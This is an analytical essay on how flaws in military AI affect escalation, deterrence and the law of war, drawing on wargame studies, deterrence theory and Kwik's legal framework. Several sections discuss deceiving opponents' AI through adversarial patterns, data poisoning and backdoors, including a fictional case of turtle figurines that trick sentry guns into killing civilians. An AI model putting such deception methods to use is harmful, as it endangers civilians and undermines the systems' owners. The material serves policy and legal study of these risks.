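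*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) studied how experts respond after an AI weapon fails. Its 107 participants formed 21 teams advising the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The researchers gave the teams different information about the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew, then asked them to set rules for its use. Neither type of information had a statistically significant effect. The weapon then failed to perform as intended and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' responses depended on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

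That suggests a malfunction can remain manageable if the other side reacts calmly. But the researchers told every team that the weapon had failed, so no team had to decide whether an enemy had caused the failure. Twenty-one teams are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of accuracy or training.

Doubt can also encourage restraint. Lin-Greenberg points out that a government can disavow the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a pilot, and a government that calls an attack a malfunction has no need to retaliate. The attacker may also want the attack to be called a malfunction, so that the flaw stays usable. The owner then keeps using a compromised system, which harms the owner but doesn't escalate the conflict.

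Exploiting an opponent's AI is more worrying when the system warns of attacks. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, worries that an opponent could interfere with AI that gathers intelligence for nuclear commanders, who might then see an imminent threat that didn't exist. Saltini gives no example of this happening. SIPRI cites the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who chose not to report a nuclear alarm that turned out to be false. But people can only doubt a warning if they have time to think and some reason to be suspicious.

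### Machines reacting to machines

Speed leaves people almost no time to stop a conflict that is already growing, but speed alone doesn't make it grow. Suppose machines on two sides respond to each other every three seconds, and each response is 20% stronger than the last. After ten responses, or 30 seconds, the violence is about six times as intense as at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If each response is 20% weaker, the intensity falls to about a tenth (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

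Exploitation can start an escalating exchange of fire between autonomous systems only if one side's system misidentifies a false signal as an attack and fires in response. Both sides must also have allowed their systems to respond without approval and without limits on escalation. Under those conditions, an opponent who only meant to make the other side waste ammunition could start a fight that neither government wanted.

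*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND report, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This may be the more worrying result, because a setting chosen to show resolve also controls how much a machine can do without human approval. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

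Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, raise a related danger, that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. An opponent could deliberately make this worse. Kunertova describes how an opponent might flood decision-support software with data that fits no pattern.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more sceptical about "flash wars". In 2023 its researchers ran games with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, in a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group had an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other didn't. The groups' ratings of nuclear risk showed no statistically significant difference, but in the last round the players without the estimate chose a harsher conventional response. Players generally expected people to keep making the important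 decisions, and CSIS doubts that any senior leader would hand them all to an algorithm in a crisis.

The first result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. With about 15 players in each group, a comparison would have only about a 50% chance of detecting even a jump from 30% to 70% in the share of players choosing some option.

Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, has a better reply to fears about machine speed. The more confident nuclear-armed states are that they could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways. States with that confidence can wait before responding, so they have little reason to rely on software for a faster response.

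By that argument, the United States and Russia should have the least need for dangerous automation, because SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure. But SIPRI notes that both countries keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, so their leaders would have less time to question a false warning. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers, which gives their leaders more time. Horowitz's argument also depends on a state's confidence, which an opponent might damage by showing that it can fool the state's warning systems.

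### Handing authority to commanders or software

A leader who fears losing contact with nuclear forces may authorise lower commanders to launch without further orders, or set up a system to launch automatically. Either step makes retaliation more certain, but also makes it easier for a mistake to start a nuclear war. The danger depends on whether the leader expects the command system to fail, and whether a commander or machine is more likely than the leader to act on bad information.

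The best evidence comes from a wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit (a cyber tool that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons), a similar weakness in its own command system, both, or neither. In the first crisis, the neighbour took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

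Many teams with a weakness decided to let lower commanders launch, or to automate the decision. One team ordered its commanders to launch nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. The plan was probably meant to deter a cyberattack, but it would also have allowed a cyberattack alone to start a nuclear war.

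Yet the weakness mostly made teams more cautious. In the first crisis, 60% of players on teams with a weakness and no exploit said the weakness led to greater nuclear restraint, and 48% said so in the second. None of these teams used nuclear weapons. Some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work.

There is also good reason to doubt that this result applies to flawed AI. The weakness in the game cut the link between leaders and their weapons, so automation looked like a solution. If the problem is that software can be fooled, automating more decisions makes it worse, and a sensible leader would give those decisions back to people. One player said the weakness encouraged both autonomous command and a return to analogue equipment. A leader would still be tempted to give authority to lower commanders, especially if the leader no longer trusted the software that relays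 information from the front.

A government might also automate for reasons unrelated to distrust. For example, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

### Trusting an exploit too much

Schneider and colleagues expected that fear of a weakness might push teams into striking first. Instead, the riskiest behaviour came from teams that had an exploit:

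| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used the exploit in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

The differences in the second column could easily be due to chance. If the four groups were about equal in size, 41% is about 12 teams and 28% is about eight. The last column is stronger evidence. Roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance of that would be well under 1%.

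The exploit seems to have worked by making other attacks look possible. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber exploit, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four did not use it. A team with the exploit could hope to temporarily disable the neighbour's nuclear weapons and destroy them before they were working again.

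Players also had more confidence in the exploit than the evidence justified. The researchers described the exploit and the weakness in nearly identical words, including the same uncertainties, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the weakness. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit added one to their plans for the second crisis anyway. Many players thought a cyberattack would be less escalatory than other options, partly because the other side might not find out who was responsible.

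Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be. A flaw in a learned model would usually be less dependable, since retraining can remove it. If planners are as confident in it as in the stronger exploit, they will overestimate its chance of success by more. For example, a planner who needs a 95% chance of success and believes the chance is 97% will go ahead even if the true chance is 80%.

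The risk of escalation begins before any AI system is deceived, because a state could attack expecting a deception to work, and the deception could then fail.

### Why the games give different answers

The Atlantic Council's participants thought the use of AI mattered little, while in RAND's game the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation. Both can be right, because leaders may not care whether an attacking drone uses AI but may still lose control of an exchange if their own machines respond too fast.

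Most of the studies also measured different things, as the table shows. Except for the workshop, they compared groups of players who faced nearly the same crisis:

| Study | What differed between groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Having an exploit, a weakness, both or neither | Response plans, including nuclear use |
| Lin-Greenberg | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | Recommended retaliation |
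| CSIS | Knowledge of the rival's AI | Choice of response and ratings of nuclear risk |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Weapon accuracy, crew training and China's posture | Rules for the weapon and response to its failure |
| Atlantic Council workshop | Nothing | Ranking of responses |

In all four games in the table, the opponent followed a script. CSIS's fictional rival escalated in every round whatever the players did, and Lin-Greenberg's teams had no opposing team. Scripting makes comparisons between groups fairer, because every player faces the same provocation. But escalation is a series of reactions, and a scripted opponent can't be frightened, provoked or reassured. These games are therefore better evidence of how people respond to one event than of whether a conflict would keep escalating.

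These games are also poorly suited to studying machine speed. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to agree on a plan, and the two crises in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* took about three hours to play. The lack of runaway exchanges in such games is weak evidence of what machines would do in 30 seconds.

The 9% of second-crisis games in which teams used nuclear weapons also shouldn't be read as the chance of nuclear war in a real crisis of that kind. Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks because nothing real is at stake, and that a game can show an action is plausible but can't predict what a particular government will do. Differences between groups can still be informative if players in every group are equally reckless. Records of the discussions are often more useful than the totals, because they show why players with the same facts chose to strike or to wait.

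### What would a direct test need?

None of these games tested what happens when one side deliberately exploits a flaw in the other's AI. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, the exploit broke into a command system and shut it down, whereas a deception leaves the system running but giving wrong answers. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the weapon failed without any enemy action, and in Lin-Greenberg's, a missile shot down the aircraft.

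CSIS came closest, because its players chose which part of the rival's military network to attack. Those who knew about the rival's AI discussed confusing the software that advises its leaders, to slow the crisis down. They were wary of attacking data centres, which often stand next to civilian power and telecommunications equipment. Players who didn't know about the rival's AI preferred to attack the rival's weapons. Some of them worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its models working from old information and make their advice even worse. These are good reasons to think the choice of target matters, but the scripted rival could not be deceived, so the game couldn't show the consequences.

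A direct test would keep the damage the same and vary only the cause. For example, each team with an AI weapon could learn that it had killed the same number of foreign sailors. Some teams would learn that the weapon had malfunctioned, some that an enemy had deceived it, and some would have to guess the cause. Other teams could play the foreign government, which might not believe any of these explanations.

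Such a test would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of teams that retaliate. With three groups of five-person teams, that would be nearly 600 players, about as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited over two years. Workshops are much easier to organise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) draws on a one-day meeting of more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society about AI in nuclear command. Their judgement can help a researcher decide what to test, but it can't replace a comparison between groups.

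AI players could make large experiments cheaper. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players took part in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. In their War on the Rocks article, they call for games designed like scientific experiments and repeated many times. They also argue that researchers first need to calibrate the AI players, since nobody yet knows what makes the players escalate.

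Lamparth and colleagues' results support that caution. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the same Taiwan game as their human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, while GPT-4 did so for only eight. Simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. Both models are now very old, and current ones may imitate people better, but a researcher would have to compare their choices with those of human players before relying on simulated players.

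Real crises also provide evidence. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that technology companies neglect a real danger of this kind while worrying about imaginary ones. A near miss can show that a danger exists, but not how much AI added to it, because nobody can rerun the crisis without the AI.

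## Does a known weakness strengthen or weaken deterrence?

Deterrence means preventing an opponent from acting by threatening a response that would make the action not worth taking. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that the opponent must understand the threat, believe it, and expect to escape punishment by complying. Because all three conditions depend on the opponent's beliefs, a weakness that nobody knows about has no effect on deterrence, although it may decide the war if deterrence fails.

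First-strike stability is a narrower idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes it as a situation in which neither side feels pressure to attack first. War is still possible, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

Suppose a leader in a crisis expects damage of 100 if the other side strikes first, 90 from retaliation if the leader's own side strikes first, and none if neither side strikes. If q is the chance that the other side is about to strike, the expected damage from waiting is 100q, so striking first looks better only when q is above 90%. Now suppose the leader learns of a flaw that would cut the damage from the other side's retaliation to 30. Striking first then looks better whenever q is above 30%. The other side may realise this and become more afraid of an attack, which gives it a reason to strike first too.

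### Who knows, and what is the system for?

A weakness's effect on deterrence depends mostly on who knows about it and what the flawed system does. In the table, the owner is the state whose system has, or is thought to have, the flaw, and the rival is the state that might exploit it.

| What the system supports | Only the rival knows of the flaw | Both sides know | The rival wrongly believes there is a flaw |
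|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | The owner may attack and be surprised | The owner has less reason to attack | The rival may take risks it can't afford |
| Search for the rival's nuclear forces | The owner may strike, and the rival can still retaliate | The owner has less reason to strike first | The rival may neglect to protect its forces |
| Nuclear retaliation | Both sides may stand firm in a crisis | The owner may compromise, repair the flaw or rush to use its weapons | The rival may attack and suffer retaliation |

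A known flaw in a system makes its owner easier to deter if the system is for attacking, but less able to deter others if it is for retaliating.

### A secret way to disable nuclear retaliation

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains why a secret flaw in nuclear retaliation is dangerous. The paper is about computer intrusions into the systems that carry warnings and launch orders, but most of its reasoning depends on secrecy and also applies to a deceived model.

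A common explanation of war is that states fight when they disagree about what a war would bring. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a conventional war would cost each of them 20. If both expect an even fight, each expects to get 30 from it (50 − 20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30. Now suppose A secretly raises its chance of winning to 95%. A expects 75 from war (95 − 20) and demands at least that much, while B still thinks the odds are even and insists on at least 30. These demands add up to 105, so no split satisfies both. If B knew the real odds, it would expect to lose 15 by fighting (5 − 20) and would accept almost any offer.

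Nuclear weapons usually prevent this kind of disagreement. Most weapons become less useful once an enemy understands them, but a nuclear missile loses little, because even one that gets through can destroy a capital. The Soviet Union could therefore parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace, because both superpowers had a similar idea of what a war would do to them.

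A cyber operation loses most of its value when the target learns of it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A warning detailed enough to convince the target is usually detailed enough to help it fix the problem, while a vague one sounds like a bluff.

A state that has secretly disabled a rival's nuclear command can't use that fact to make the rival back down. The rival still believes its deterrent works and expects the attacker to give way, but the attacker knows it doesn't need to, so both may stand firm until one of them attacks. The rival's allies may also take risks that they would avoid if they knew the truth.

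Gartzke and Lindsay describe what happens in other cases:

| What the target detects | Its nuclear command is sound | An attacker has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| A problem it can't fix in time | The attacker can bluff | The attacker can briefly coerce the target |
| A problem it believes it has fixed | Hostility may spiral | Hostility may spiral |

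In the middle row, the target may instead use its weapons before it loses them. If it gives in, it can go back on the deal once it has repaired the system. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a crisis between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous, because the strong state is better able to compromise the other's command system and the weak one is less able to notice. They still think the overall risk of nuclear war is tiny and that these operations increase it only slightly.

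### How well does the argument hold up?

The attacker would need to be extremely confident in the exploit, since a single missile that still launches can destroy a city. Suppose the target has 20 missiles and the exploit has a 95% chance of stopping each one. If the failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one missile launches (1 − 0.95²⁰). If all the missiles depend on the same flawed component, they all fail or all work, and the chance that any launches is only 5%. Correlated failure makes a first strike much more tempting. Using different systems makes it much more likely that a few missiles survive, which may be enough to deter an attack.

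Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reaches a similar conclusion about command networks. A network with a few central hubs makes an attacker more certain of an attack's effects, which encourages deliberate escalation. Many small hubs and alternative routes reduce that certainty, but if such a network also carries conventional military traffic, its complexity makes accidents more likely. Schneider considers manipulated data the most dangerous kind of cyberattack, because operators who discover it may stop trusting any information from the system.

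Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that a target can't always repair a known flaw immediately. With nuclear forces, the delay could be very long. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The class should remain in service until late in the century. If a rival used AI to discover a basic flaw in its design, the rival could reveal the flaw and still exploit it. Revealing it would reduce the risk of a war caused by secrecy, but could leave the United States open to coercion for years.

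A more serious gap is that Gartzke and Lindsay's table omits an attacker who wrongly believes it has a working exploit. They expect deterrence to hold when the nuclear command system is sound and the target detects nothing, but the attacker also has to know that the system is sound. The leader in the first example, who thinks the loss from retaliation has fallen from 90 to 30, would strike when the chance of being attacked was 40%, expecting to lose 30 instead of 40. If the exploit didn't work, the leader would lose 90, and deterrence would have failed even though the target's forces worked. The players' overconfidence in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggests that this mistake is easy to make.

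### When do states reveal a hidden capability?

States sometimes give up a secret for political gain. In *Conceal or Reveal* (Winter 2019–20), Green and Long argue that this makes more sense in a long peacetime competition than earlier research suggested. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could develop a similar one and the opponent seems unlikely to respond effectively.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives several Cold War examples. One is CANOPY WING, an American programme that, according to East German intelligence, aimed to interfere with Soviet military command, including nuclear command. The United States allegedly kept it secret, which made sense because the programme was unique and the flaws it relied on would probably have been quite easy for the Soviets to fix.

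After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, by contrast, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. The intercepts showed that the Soviets had lied about the attack. Revealing them risked a useful but not unique capability, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. This fits Green and Long's argument but doesn't show that the deception was the reason, since stealth may simply have been hard to counter.

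Secrecy also has a military drawback. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon may not work if secrecy keeps anyone from practising with it. Green and Long quote an American wargamer who called secret capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players learned nothing about them and had to trust that they would work. Planners who have to take an exploit on trust can easily become too confident in it.

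Green and Long's reasoning suggests that a state that can fool a rival's image classifier should usually keep this secret, because the rival may need only days to retrain the classifier. A flaw in an expensive sensor is a better candidate for disclosure. Revealing the effect while hiding the cause would be harder than it was with stealth, since the rival has its own copy of the model and can look for the flaw. But even a vague claim might be useful. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal a little about a capability to make competitors spend money on countermeasures. In response, a rival might retrain its models unnecessarily and make them less accurate on normal data.

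This is harder with more than two sides. *The Elusive Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) notes that Cold War ideas about stability assumed two opponents, but that there are now nine nuclear powers. If the United States showed North Korea that it could disrupt North Korean missiles, China and Russia would learn from it too, and might wonder whether their own missiles had the same flaw.

### Can deception protect nuclear forces?

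Many analysts worry that AI will combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors to find mobile missiles and submarines, leaving states without a second-strike capability. Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) that deception can prevent this. Geist and Blumenthal had made part of this case in *Military Deception* (2019), where they wrote that "technologies of misdirection are winning".

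In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) gives two reasons more sensors might not help. The first is that some of the data may be false, and extra sensors don't help if the same decoy works on all of them. To decide which reports to ignore, the searcher needs a theory of how the hider is cheating, but any data that could support the theory may be false too.

The second reason is that combining reports can take too much computing. If each of 50 reports could describe a real launcher or a decoy, there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion, and each new report doubles the number. More information also rules out some combinations, but the launchers may move before the software finishes.

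Lin points out that this applies to the hardest cases. In ordinary cases, the software may work well, and it can often find an approximate answer much faster than a perfect one. This is a good objection when the targets are tanks, since destroying most of an enemy's tanks may win the battle, but it is much weaker when the targets are nuclear launchers. If software has an independent 95% chance of finding each of 50 launchers, it has only an 8% chance of finding them all. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, it would need to find each one 99.8% of the time, and the attacker would still have to destroy them. A modest deception could therefore make a disarming strike too risky.

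The hider also knows its own equipment and can test countermeasures in simulated attacks, while the searcher has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures will be. Geist therefore thinks AI would help the hider more than the searcher. Karadeniz (2025), in another review, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. RAND had difficulty hiding a Jeep with a printed pattern, but this is a weak objection because a missile force can also use ordinary decoys and keep moving.

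Lin thinks it absurd to expect a nuclear state to let its forces become vulnerable without responding, but a state can respond only if it knows about the vulnerability. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by Long and Green, argues that the United States was much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed, both during and after the Cold War. The Soviets responded to American tracking of their submarines after a spy ring told them about it, and the United States then needed years to recover some of the capability.

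Horowitz finds reasonable arguments on both sides. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters. But a launcher may move before a missile reaches it, and small underwater drones have little power and can't communicate easily. These problems would remain even if the software recognised every target perfectly.

Deception can protect nuclear forces without deterring an attack. Suppose a state has 50 launchers, and an attacker's software reports finding exactly 50. If 20 of those are decoys, the attacker may think it can destroy the whole force, strike, and then suffer retaliation from the 20 launchers it missed. To prevent the attack, the state needs the attacker to know that there are decoys, but not which ones. The United States apparently used the same kind of partial disclosure with stealth.

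### Conventional forces

A secret flaw can also make a conventional war more likely, as the territory example showed. But states usually know less about each other's conventional forces to begin with, so one more secret changes less. They can also learn from the first battles and negotiate before the damage becomes catastrophic, which leaders in a nuclear war may not have the chance to do.

A flaw in an attacking force can strengthen deterrence if both sides know about it. Suppose a leader will invade only with at least a two-thirds chance of success, and expects an 80% chance with a drone fleet. The leader then learns that the defender has a 50% chance of exploiting a flaw in the fleet, and that successfully exploiting it would cut the invasion's chance of success to 20%. The overall chance falls to 50%, so the leader doesn't invade. A known flaw in an air-defence system would have the opposite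 effect, because it would make attacking the owner more attractive. Many drones can both attack and defend, so revealing a flaw in them could make their owner less likely to start a war but more likely to be attacked.

China and the United States already know that military AI can fail, as the Chinese training that Defense One describes and the Defense Science Board's advice show. But this general knowledge may not make either side cautious, because each can still think the other's systems are worse. Suppose each side's fleet has an independent 50% chance of failing, and each side judges the enemy's chance correctly but puts its own at 20%. Each then thinks there is a 40% chance that only the enemy's fleet will fail and a 10% chance that only its own will. In fact, both chances are 25%.

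General doubt is more useful when the task is to find every nuclear launcher, because the attacker only needs to doubt that its software is almost perfect, even if it thinks the software is no worse than anyone else's.

### How a weakness changes the owner's behaviour

A state that discovers a flaw in its nuclear forces may respond by automating or delegating launch decisions, as many teams did in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Horowitz argues that confidence in second-strike forces discourages risky uses of AI, and suggests that vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate, as may authoritarian leaders who distrust their own soldiers. This risk is a strong reason not to reveal a flaw in a weak state's nuclear command, even when Green and Long's criteria favour disclosure.

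Horowitz also expects people to trust a technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. A publicised failure could speed up the shift from too much trust to too little. Operators who slightly distrust a missile-warning system may check its alarms more carefully, but if they distrust it too much, they may ignore a system that could have helped them recognise a false alarm. Horowitz admits that there isn't yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, so his argument is best treated as a prediction.

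Lonergan is wary of any general answer, because "there is no one 'deterrence' and no one 'military AI.'" For example, autonomy could make a threat more credible, since the other side may doubt that anyone would stop the machine, but the same doubt could make a promise of restraint less credible.

Lonergan also doubts that states can deter the development of very advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a strategy called "mutually-assured AI malfunction" to prevent a dangerous race to build it. For this strategy to work, a state would need to know when its rival was close to a dangerous capability, and Lonergan thinks reliable signs of this would be hard to define. Deterring a specific use of military AI seems more realistic.

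### Should a state "deter by ambiguity"?

In the Atlantic Council report, Kunertova recommends that NATO "deter by ambiguity". The alliance would show that it is resilient but hide how its most sensitive AI works, so that an adversary can't judge how much it would lose by attacking. NATO would also warn that interfering with its decision-support systems could have serious consequences, without saying exactly what would trigger a response or what the response would be. But Gartzke and Lindsay write, "Ambiguity does not deter." They think all it can do is help a weak state pass for a strong one.

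Hiding how a system works is sensible, since the attacks on Go programs depended heavily on access to the target. But secrecy also prevents NATO from correcting a rival who wrongly thinks it has found a flaw. NATO would do better to show that its forces can keep fighting when their AI fails, for instance by holding public exercises with the software switched off. A rival could then see that even a successful exploit would achieve little, without learning how to build one. Kunertova recommends both ambiguity and demonstrations of resilience, and the demonstrations are probably more useful.

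A vague threat is harder to defend. It avoids committing NATO to respond to every minor intrusion, but a rival might not realise that a particular attack would provoke a serious response. The danger is greatest if the same software supports both conventional and nuclear operations, because the rival might intend only to confuse a conventional commander. Kunertova separately advises the allies to agree on their thresholds among themselves. They could keep most of these private and still make clear that they would treat interference with nuclear command differently.

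Ambiguity is riskiest when it concerns whether nuclear retaliation would work. Being underestimated can be acceptable for a conventional force, and may even help it win a battle. But a nuclear force is mainly meant to deter attack, and it has already failed at that if an enemy underestimates it. Its owner should therefore make it obvious that launch orders can get through in several independent ways, while keeping the details secret.

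## What do the law of war and agreements between states limit?

The law of war lets armed forces deceive each other, within limits. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of the law of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means making the enemy believe that the law entitles them to protection or requires them to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender and then shooting the people who come to accept the surrender, and if this happened often, soldiers would stop accepting surrenders.

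Two other duties limit deception. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces must tell civilians from fighters and direct their operations only at military targets. Under the rule of precaution, they must take constant care to spare civilians in every military operation. Anyone who carries out an attack has further duties, such as checking that the target is military and calling off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

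When one side's machine fires because of the other side's trick, it isn't obvious which side is attacking.

### The turtles and the sentry guns

Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute, illustrates the problem with a fictional case in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). A state called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday, the guns kill dozens of civilians on their way home from the market. All were carrying turtle figurines that a vendor had handed out that morning. Alpha withdraws the guns after a public outcry. Weeks later, its investigators conclude that its enemy, Beta, made the turtles with a pattern that caused the guns to misidentify them as rifles.

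If Beta had hacked the guns and aimed them itself, most lawyers would agree that Beta was the attacker. But Beta never controlled the guns, so it can say that Alpha's weapons did the shooting, and Alpha can say that it could not have detected the trick. If neither side counts as the attacker, neither had to consider beforehand whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

### Kwik's five categories

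Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, proposes deciding this based on what the deceiver knew and wanted. The framework covers adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors. A false positive means the machine detects a target that isn't there, and a false negative means it misses a real one.

| Kwik's category | What the deceiver wants | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
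| Military false positive | The machine fires at its owner's forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The machine fires at civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The machine wastes its fire, on anything | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee harm |
| False negative | The machine spares the deceiver's forces | Normally no |
| Random drop | The machine makes more errors of any kind | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee harm |

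Deception can be lawful even when the deceiver is considered an attacker. For example, it can be legal to trick an enemy's robot tank into firing at another enemy tank. But the deceiver then has all of an attacker's duties, so it might have to wait until few civilians are nearby.

Whether a deceiver counts as the attacker depends largely on how well it can foresee the harm. Suppose Beta corrupts the training data of Alpha's weapon so that it fires more readily, but Alpha won't use the weapon until next month and hasn't decided where. Kwik thinks the harm is too uncertain to make Beta the attacker, though Beta may still have failed to take constant care to spare civilians. A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver chooses when to trigger it.

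This is reasonable in a single case, but it means that someone who poisons data is less likely to have an attacker's duties, because the harm is further away and harder to picture. Yet poisoned data may harm more people than any printed pattern, since it can affect every copy of a model for as long as its owner uses it.

### From turtles to a wooden gun

The turtle case is a civilian false positive because Beta wanted the guns to kill civilians. Handing out the turtles was therefore an attack on civilians, which the Protocol forbids, and perhaps a war crime.

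Beta's act would still be an attack even if Beta had only wanted the guns to waste ammunition. That motive would make the case an agnostic false positive, but anyone could foresee that the guns would fire at shoppers carrying the turtles. If Beta had instead left the turtles in an empty field, the guns would have shot at plastic, and Beta would have used an ordinary ruse.

A wooden gun in an empty field is a simpler case because Article 37 lists decoys as lawful, and a missile that destroys the gun harms only the deceiver's own property. The side that fired the missile remains the attacker. Kwik's framework doesn't strictly apply, since it is limited to tricks that work only on AI and a wooden gun can also fool a person.

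The case is harder if the wooden gun is beside an occupied apartment building. On the traditional view, the side that fires is still the attacker, and the side that placed the decoy may have broken its separate duty to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. Kwik's reasoning about foreseeable harm could make the side that placed the decoy an attacker too. But one of his main reasons for shifting responsibility is that the system's owner often can't detect a pattern designed for a machine. That reason is much weaker for a wooden gun, which a person with a better photograph might recognise, so the traditional view seems right for plain decoys.

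One of Kwik's own examples also suggests keeping the framework narrow. During the Second World War, false British intelligence led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to divert the bombs from Germany's real targets and could foresee that some would hit homes. If foreseeable harm were enough to make a deception an attack, Britain would have been attacking its own people with German bombs, which is hard to accept. The turtle case is different because Alpha occupies the town, and the Protocol's rules on attacks explicitly cover a state's own territory while an enemy controls it.

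### Where other lawyers draw the line

Kwik builds on earlier work about hacking, including the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. The *Oslo Manual* holds that a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible in proportion to the degree and duration of that control. A hacker who only partly interferes with the weapon becomes responsible by choosing its targets, or by intending it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. But if the hacker merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the *Oslo Manual* suggests that the legal duties of an attacker stay with the weapon's owner. If the two sides are fighting over control, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

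Kwik disagrees about merely foreseeable harm. He argues that the deceiver should have an attacker's duties in that case too, because even a careful owner often can't notice the deception until the weapon fires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a similar work on cyber operations, partly supports him, since it counts an operation as an attack if it foreseeably causes injury or damage.

William Boothby, a leading contributor to the *Tallinn Manual*, describes a "parry", in which a defender turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. A defender who does this isn't using the weapon as its own and so doesn't become the attacker.

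Beskrestnov says jamming made the Russian drones that attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 hit the city more or less at random. If he is right, Boothby would probably call the jamming a parry. Kwik's framework doesn't cover jamming, which also works on machines without AI, but if the same reasoning applied, the jamming would be a random drop. Ukraine might then have an attacker's duties the next time it jammed drones, because it could now foresee the result. It could still jam lawfully if it expected the military benefit to justify the risk to civilians. Even so, it seems wrong to treat a city's defenders as the attackers when Russia launched the drones and chose what they would do after losing their signals.

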